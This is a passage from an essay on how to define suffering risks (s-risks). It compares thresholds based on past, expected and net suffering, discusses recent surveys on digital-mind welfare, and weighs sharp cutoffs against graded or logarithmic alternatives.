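Whether the 0.01% case meets the expected threshold depends on how badly the programs suffer. If they are in agony, they suffer 10^-4 × 10^20 = 10^16 units. This amount equals X, so the case meets both the expected and historical thresholds. It is only 0.01% of M, however, and if the rest of the civilisation is happy, the case isn't net-negative even at 100:1. If the programs are only mildly unhappy, the total is 10^13 units, which is below the expected threshold.

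The strength of the arguments that s-risks are unlikely also depends on the definition. DiGiovanni mentions that most intelligent agents have goals other than increasing suffering, and 80,000 Hours says that they generally seek happiness and avoid suffering. These are good reasons to doubt that the whole universe will end up in agony, since that would take enormous resources and probably a deliberate effort. But they are much weaker reasons to doubt that people will spread wildlife to a million planets, because that could happen through indifference or a love of nature, without anyone wanting the suffering.

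The same is true of arguments on the other side. Like Althaus and Gloor, the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* argues that s-risks could come about in many independent ways. It defines s-risks by comparison with past suffering, and points out that in a huge population, harm to a tiny fraction could be enough to qualify. Suppose there are ten independent ways to exceed the historical threshold, each with a probability of 2%. The chance of at least one is about 18%. If only one of the ten could cause 1% of M, the chance of an s-risk under the worst-possible threshold is at most 2%. The argument is therefore much weaker when the threshold excludes most of the pathways.

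Lukas Gloor, who prefers the relative definition, wrote in a 2022 comment under MichaelA's post that s-risks "don't seem crazy unlikely to me". He added that if particularly bad futures are really unlikely, s-risks could still be negligible in practice for people who don't focus strongly on suffering.

Probabilities are especially hard to interpret under a relative definition, because they also determine which futures count as suffering risks. For example, suppose two forecasts both give the miserable minority a 20% chance, but one gives agony everywhere a chance of 1 in a trillion and the other 1 in 10,000. In both forecasts, no other future contains much suffering.

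- In the first forecast, suffering from other causes is 10^8 units, so the miserable minority qualifies. The probability of an s-risk is 20%.
- In the second, suffering from other causes is 10^16 units, so the minority doesn't qualify. The probability of an s-risk is 0.01%.

The second forecast contains nearly five million times as much expected suffering, but its probability of an s-risk is 2,000 times lower. Reporting only that probability could make the much worse forecast sound reassuring.

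### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Surveys rarely ask about s-risks directly, and the closest figures from recent years use other thresholds.

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts in February and March 2025, including AI researchers, philosophers and forecasters. They asked whether the combined welfare of all digital minds would be positive or negative ten years after the first one was created, assuming the first was a machine-learning system created by 2040. Of the 52 who answered, 20% expected the balance to be negative, and the median answer was slightly positive. Worried respondents mentioned neglect, mistreatment, monotonous work and suffering during training. Optimists thought people might design the minds to be happy, or that happier minds might be more productive.

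The 20% is a share of the respondents, not the probability of an s-risk. The question was about the balance "in expectation", so someone who saw a 30% chance of terrible suffering and a 70% chance of great happiness could have answered that the balance would be positive. The question also had no minimum size and no exchange rate. The respondents' median forecast was that digital minds would together have the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years. If that many minds suffered at the average human rate for ten years, the total would be about 0.3% of all human suffering so far. The threshold of 1,000H is 350,000 times larger, even with insects left out. A negative balance in the first decade could still be an early sign of something much larger. Caviola and Saad also caution that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds especially important.

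In April 2026, in the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse wrote that he and the philosopher Will MacAskill did not think negative futures "very unlikely in absolute terms". They had left such futures out of a series of essays only to keep its argument focused. He meant futures with negative value, which is closest to the net-negative threshold, and gave neither a number nor an exchange rate. 80,000 Hours guesses that such outcomes are much less likely than extinction. The two views are compatible only if extinction is fairly likely.

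In a question from the AI 2025 Forecasting Survey community on the forecasting site Metaculus, 29 people put the probability that advanced AI would be "extremely negative for humanity in the long run" at 59.6%. This is hardly evidence about s-risks, because painless extinction would presumably count as extremely negative for humanity, while vast suffering among animals or digital minds might not.

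Loosely worded thresholds have caused similar trouble in surveys on existential risk. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* had given a probability of about 65% to outcomes that they expected many respected effective altruists to put at only 10%. The commenter thought that a question about whether the future would fall short of its maximum potential called for especially high probabilities, because people are unlikely to arrange everything perfectly. Another commenter, on *How likely do you think it is that the overall value of the future …*, discussed how respondents had understood a "drastic" loss of the future's value. They suspected that some took it to mean a loss of at least 30% and others at least 50%, and would have preferred the question to specify a percentage or ask what fraction of the future's value people expected to lose.

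A survey on s-risks could likewise ask for the probability of suffering more than 1,000, a million or a billion times as great as all human suffering so far. Readers could then use the answer for whichever threshold they preferred. The survey would still need separate questions about how much of the suffering was severe and how much happiness there was alongside it.

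## Whether the definition needs a sharp cutoff

A survey question needs a number, because forecasters have to know what they are forecasting. Someone deciding whether to prevent a disaster may not need one. The researcher who proposed the net-negative cutoff made this point in the same forum thread. The person who started the thread wanted to write about something that might cause a lot of suffering, and had spent time trying to decide whether it was an s-risk by the usual definitions. The researcher's advice was not to worry too much:

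1. A cutoff matters in itself only if something important changes there.
2. Something important does change when a catastrophe becomes so severe that humanity can never recover, so it is worth distinguishing existential risks from merely catastrophic ones.
3. Nothing similar happens at any particular amount of suffering.
4. People should therefore treat a risk just under the bar for an s-risk in the same way as one just over it.

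Derek Parfit's comparison of two wars, one that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone, illustrates the researcher's point. With today's population, the first would leave about 80 million people, whose descendants could rebuild. The second kills only another 1% of humanity, but it also prevents every later generation from existing. Suffering has no comparable point where a small increase makes such a large difference. If the threshold is 1,000 units, going from 999 to 1,000 adds one unit, just as going from 500 to 501 does.

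### Points of no return

But bad conditions can become permanent. MichaelA mentions "desired dystopias", bad futures that many of their inhabitants favour. In one example, huge numbers of wild animals or digital minds suffer because humanity never realises that this is a problem.

In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi describe two ways such a future could become almost impossible to change. A government could use advanced AI systems to enforce its constitution, and the systems could keep exact copies of themselves and check that their goals had not drifted. Or groups could divide up space and keep the parts they first claimed, if star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to conquer. MacAskill and Assadi think something of this kind is at least as likely as extinction this century.

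Suppose a regime causes one unit of suffering per century. If it has a 1% chance of falling each year, it will last 100 years on average and cause one unit. If the yearly chance is one in a million, it will last a million years on average and cause 10,000 units. Each time the chance halves, the expected suffering doubles, with no jump at any point. But a new technology could reduce the chance from 1% to almost nothing within a few years, which in practice would be a point of no return.

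Suffering can become permanent, but this doesn't happen at any particular amount. A regime that rules one city could be as permanent as one that rules a galaxy. In Greaves's sadist case, the suffering is astronomical in amount but not permanent. Permanence is a good reason to ask whether anyone could later stop the suffering, but not a reason to set the threshold at 1,000 times past suffering instead of 500 times.

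Permanence also affects when people have to act. *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord, dates an existential catastrophe to the moment when humanity loses its potential, even if the visible disaster comes much later, as it might with climate change. The regime in the example would take 100,000 years to cause 1,000 units of suffering, but the last chance to stop it might come in its first decade.

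The researcher's second premise is also weaker than it looks. Extinction is a clear point of no return, but the wider category of existential risk has no sharp boundary. Greaves would count a dictatorship as an existential catastrophe even if it had a 1% chance of falling, so recovery need not be impossible. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, argues that if "unrecoverable" only means that recovery is unlikely, there is little reason to draw a sharp line. Even a setback as small as the 2008 financial crisis might slightly raise the chance of premature extinction.

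### How neighbouring terms handle size

MichaelA quotes the definition of global catastrophic risks from a 2008 book edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who use the term loosely for risks of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. An earthquake that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage would not qualify, while an influenza pandemic that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion would. They leave the cases in between vague and see no need for a precise cutoff "at this stage".

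Others soon treated the clear case as a minimum. Baum (2009) wrote in a review of the book that Bostrom and Ćirković define global catastrophes as events that cause at least roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damages. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) also gives their figures as an example of a threshold. This reading excludes a disaster that kills 3 million people and does little economic damage, although Bostrom and Ćirković had left such cases open.

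Aird (2020), in *Collection of some definitions of global catastrophic risks (GCRs)*, shows how far apart the thresholds are. Some people who work on existential risk would put the cutoff at about 100 million deaths. The Global Challenges Foundation uses 10% of the world's population, which is now about 800 million people, or 80 times the 10 million deaths in the 2008 example. Aird planned to keep using the term "global catastrophic risk" loosely.

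Covid-19 shows that people may doubt whether an event counts as a global catastrophe even when it clearly fits the definition. Arepo notes that it probably killed more than 20 million people and cost more than $10 trillion, but is unsure whether people who focus on the long-term future usually treat it as one. A threshold set as a fixed sum of money also becomes outdated as the economy grows. The world economy had grown about 2.5-fold in the previous 20 years, so a loss of $10 trillion in around 2000 would have been about 2.5 times as large a share of it.

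The definition of existential risk leaves unsettled how much of its potential humanity must lose. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* reports that Ord deliberately leaves the thresholds vague but says that "very little" of the potential remains. The post suggests "the vast majority" must be lost, and calls smaller lasting losses "non-existential trajectory changes", which can still be important. Greaves considers half a reasonable threshold. Losing 60% of the future's expected value would then be an existential catastrophe, though presumably not by Ord's standard. Greaves thinks some vagueness in the definition is desirable because the concept is vague in the same way.

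Bostrom also wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. The same test applies to s-risks, since it hardly matters where the cutoff is if few likely futures are near it. In the earlier table of six futures, any multiplier from 3 to a million gives the same results under the total threshold, but those futures were chosen to be far apart.

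MacAskill and Assadi doubt that futures divide so neatly, partly because groups with different values may share space. If one group fills its territory with suffering minds, the total amount of suffering depends on whether it controls a thousandth, a hundredth or a tenth of the galaxies. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about their argument, defended a weaker version of Bostrom's condition, in which most of the things that could permanently lead civilisation away from the best outcomes would leave it with less than 10% of the value it could have had. Even if this is true, it doesn't show a gap in the amounts of suffering, because a future can lose 90% of its value by being mostly empty.

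### What people need a definition for

How sharp a cutoff should be depends on what people want to do with the term.

For people who only want to name a subject, a few clear cases on each side are enough. Someone collecting essays on s-risks does not have to decide whether 900 times past suffering would qualify. The original definition is good enough for this purpose, even though "vastly" is vague, because readers can understand it without first making a forecast.

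A comparison with expected suffering is more useful for choosing priorities, since the amount of past suffering is a poor guide to which future suffering is most worth preventing. But any cutoff can mislead people who try to minimise the probability of crossing it. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 units of suffering, and people can make two disasters milder but not prevent them. They could reduce one from 1,001 units to 999, or the other from 1,000,000 to 2,000. Only reducing the smaller disaster would avert an s-risk, but reducing the larger one would prevent 499,000 times as much suffering.

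MacAskill and Assadi give a similar example about existential risk, in which a world government would remove a 1% risk of extinction but make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If the future is worth 100 with neither extinction nor the government, its expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Bostrom's maxipok rule still favours the government, because it ranks options only by the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe.

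People with different values who want to cooperate need a threshold they can all apply. Greaves writes that if a definition of existential catastrophe is purely descriptive, people can agree on which events qualify but disagree about how bad they are. If the definition refers to value, the disagreement can instead be about which events qualify, even though everyone agrees that those events are very bad. She thinks neither kind of definition is clearly better for discussion.

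For an agreement about s-risks, a descriptive threshold seems better because the parties have to know what they have promised to prevent. A minimum amount of severe suffering would work, while the net-negative cutoff would require them to agree first on an exchange rate between happiness and suffering. The minimum should also be high. Gloor suggests that people might accept a rule to avoid greatly harming other people's values when this doesn't require an unreasonable sacrifice. Under this rule, someone who cares mainly about creating happiness might change their plans to prevent a galaxy of torture, but probably not to prevent a few headaches.

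Probability estimates need the sharpest cutoff. A series of questions on Metaculus defined a global catastrophe as an event that reduces the human population by at least 10% within five years. The 10% figure is arbitrary, but it means that forecasters who give different answers disagree about the same event. An equivalent question about s-risks would need a fixed multiple of past suffering, an end date for measuring that past suffering, and a rule for counting animals. A threshold based on expected suffering would be a poor choice, because two forecasters with different expectations would be answering different questions.

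### Importance by definition

Gloor wanted the definition to ensure that s-risks, if people can do enough about them, are always a top priority for longtermists who focus on suffering. Longtermists give priority to improving the long-term future. One could object that Gloor's approach makes "s-risks matter" true by definition. Anyone could make a cause important by defining it to include only the important cases.

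The objection is partly right. If an s-risk has to account for a large share of expected suffering, people who want to reduce expected suffering have, by definition, a reason to care about s-risks. But the definition doesn't show that any particular event is an s-risk, or that anyone can prevent it. Similarly, emergencies are urgent by definition, but people still have to find out whether there is an emergency.

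The definition also guarantees less than it seems to. The most that anyone can gain by preventing an event is its probability times the suffering it would cause, and they may achieve only a tiny part of this. For example:

- A disaster that would cause 10^16 units of suffering has a probability of one in a thousand, so its expected suffering is 10^13 units. If a project can reduce the probability by only a billionth of its value, it prevents 10^4 units on average.
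- A smaller disaster of 10^10 units has a probability of 20%, so its expected suffering is 2 × 10^9 units. If the same money can reduce the probability by a hundredth of its value, it prevents 2 × 10^7 units.

Work on the smaller disaster does 2,000 times as much good as work on the larger one, even though its expected suffering is a five-thousandth as large. Gloor's condition that people can do enough about s-risks therefore matters a great deal.

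For people who also value happiness, the definition guarantees even less, because it compares suffering only with other suffering. Gloor wrote in a comment under MichaelA's post that s-risks, as newly defined, are unlikely to be a "rounding error" on most longtermist views, except perhaps those that weigh utopia and dystopia equally. But if someone expects 10^35 units of happiness and 10^25 of suffering, and gives suffering 100 times as much weight, preventing all the suffering would still be worth only a hundred-millionth as much as the happiness.

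One reply to the objection is that the wording prevents misunderstandings like those over the headache utopia, which is why Gloor and his colleagues adopted it. This is a good reason to build importance into a term, and writers on existential risk do the same. Greaves defines an existential catastrophe partly by how much expected value it destroys, since the reason to discuss such events is how bad they would be. Few people would complain that this makes existential catastrophes bad by definition.

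Combining claims that are true under different definitions can mislead people. In the illustrative forecast above, the probability of an s-risk was 25% when measured against past suffering and 0.12% measured against expected suffering. Someone could cite the 25% to show that s-risks are likely, and the relative definition to show that they are a top priority. Both statements would be correct, but most of the 25% would come from futures that the relative definition excludes.

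### Alternatives to a single cutoff

One alternative is to drop the cutoff and compare expected suffering directly. Arepo recommends using categories only for things that differ in kind, such as plants and animals, and not for things that differ mainly in amount, such as hills and mountains. S-risks are more like mountains. A direct comparison would also count efforts that make a disaster milder without preventing it. MacAskill and Assadi divide an action's effects on value in this way, and the same can be done for suffering. If an action reduces the probability of a disaster from p to p′ and its suffering from S to S′, then:

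pS − p′S′ = (p − p′) × S + p′ × (S − S′)

Suppose a project reduces the probability of a disaster from 10% to 8% and the suffering it would cause from 1,000,000 units to 600,000. Expected suffering falls by 52,000 units, of which 20,000 come from the lower probability and 32,000 from the milder outcome. If the threshold is 1,000 units, the disaster is an s-risk in either case, so someone who looks only at the probability of an s-risk will miss more than half of the benefit.

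The drawback of working without a cutoff is that one must estimate both probability and size, whereas a cutoff requires only a judgment that the suffering would exceed some amount. Categories are also hard to avoid altogether. MacAskill and Assadi want a "less binary" approach than a focus on existential risk, but they still propose a category of "grand challenges", defined as those where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%.

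Graded terms, such as the researcher's "catastrophic suffering risk" for something short of an s-risk, are a compromise. The researcher explained the odd name by saying that "s-risk" resembles "x-risk", while "catastrophic" recalls the lesser category of catastrophic risks. The analogy makes sense only to people who already know both terms, and adding grades also adds boundaries to argue about.

A logarithmic scale, like the one used for earthquakes, would avoid the boundaries by giving the number of powers of ten by which the suffering exceeds H. Among the six futures above, the million Earths would score 6, the miserable minority 10 and agony everywhere 20. If insects did not count, H would be about 10^15 times smaller, and a future whose victims were all human-like minds would move up by 15. The differences between such futures would not change, so people who disagreed about insects could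 still agree on which was worse and by how much.

The simplest option is to state the threshold whenever the term appears, for example "an s-risk, meaning severe suffering at least 1,000 times as great as all human suffering so far". The researcher thought people could use whichever terms they liked if they made their meaning clear, and Greaves says much the same about existential catastrophe. The history of the 10 million deaths figure suggests that others will sometimes repeat a number without its qualifications, so it is safer to say whether the number is a minimum or only an example.

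Stating how much suffering the term requires would also reduce confusion about the name. The person who started the thread complained that "existential risk" conveys how bad the outcome would be, whereas "suffering risk" could refer to any amount of suffering. "Existential risk" can mislead too, since few people would guess that the usual definition covers, as Arepo points out, a civilisation that lives happily on Earth until the sun dies but never spreads into space. But the complaint about "suffering risk" seems right, because newcomers can't be expected to know that the term excludes most suffering. "Risk of astronomical suffering" is longer but makes clear that the amount has to be enormous.
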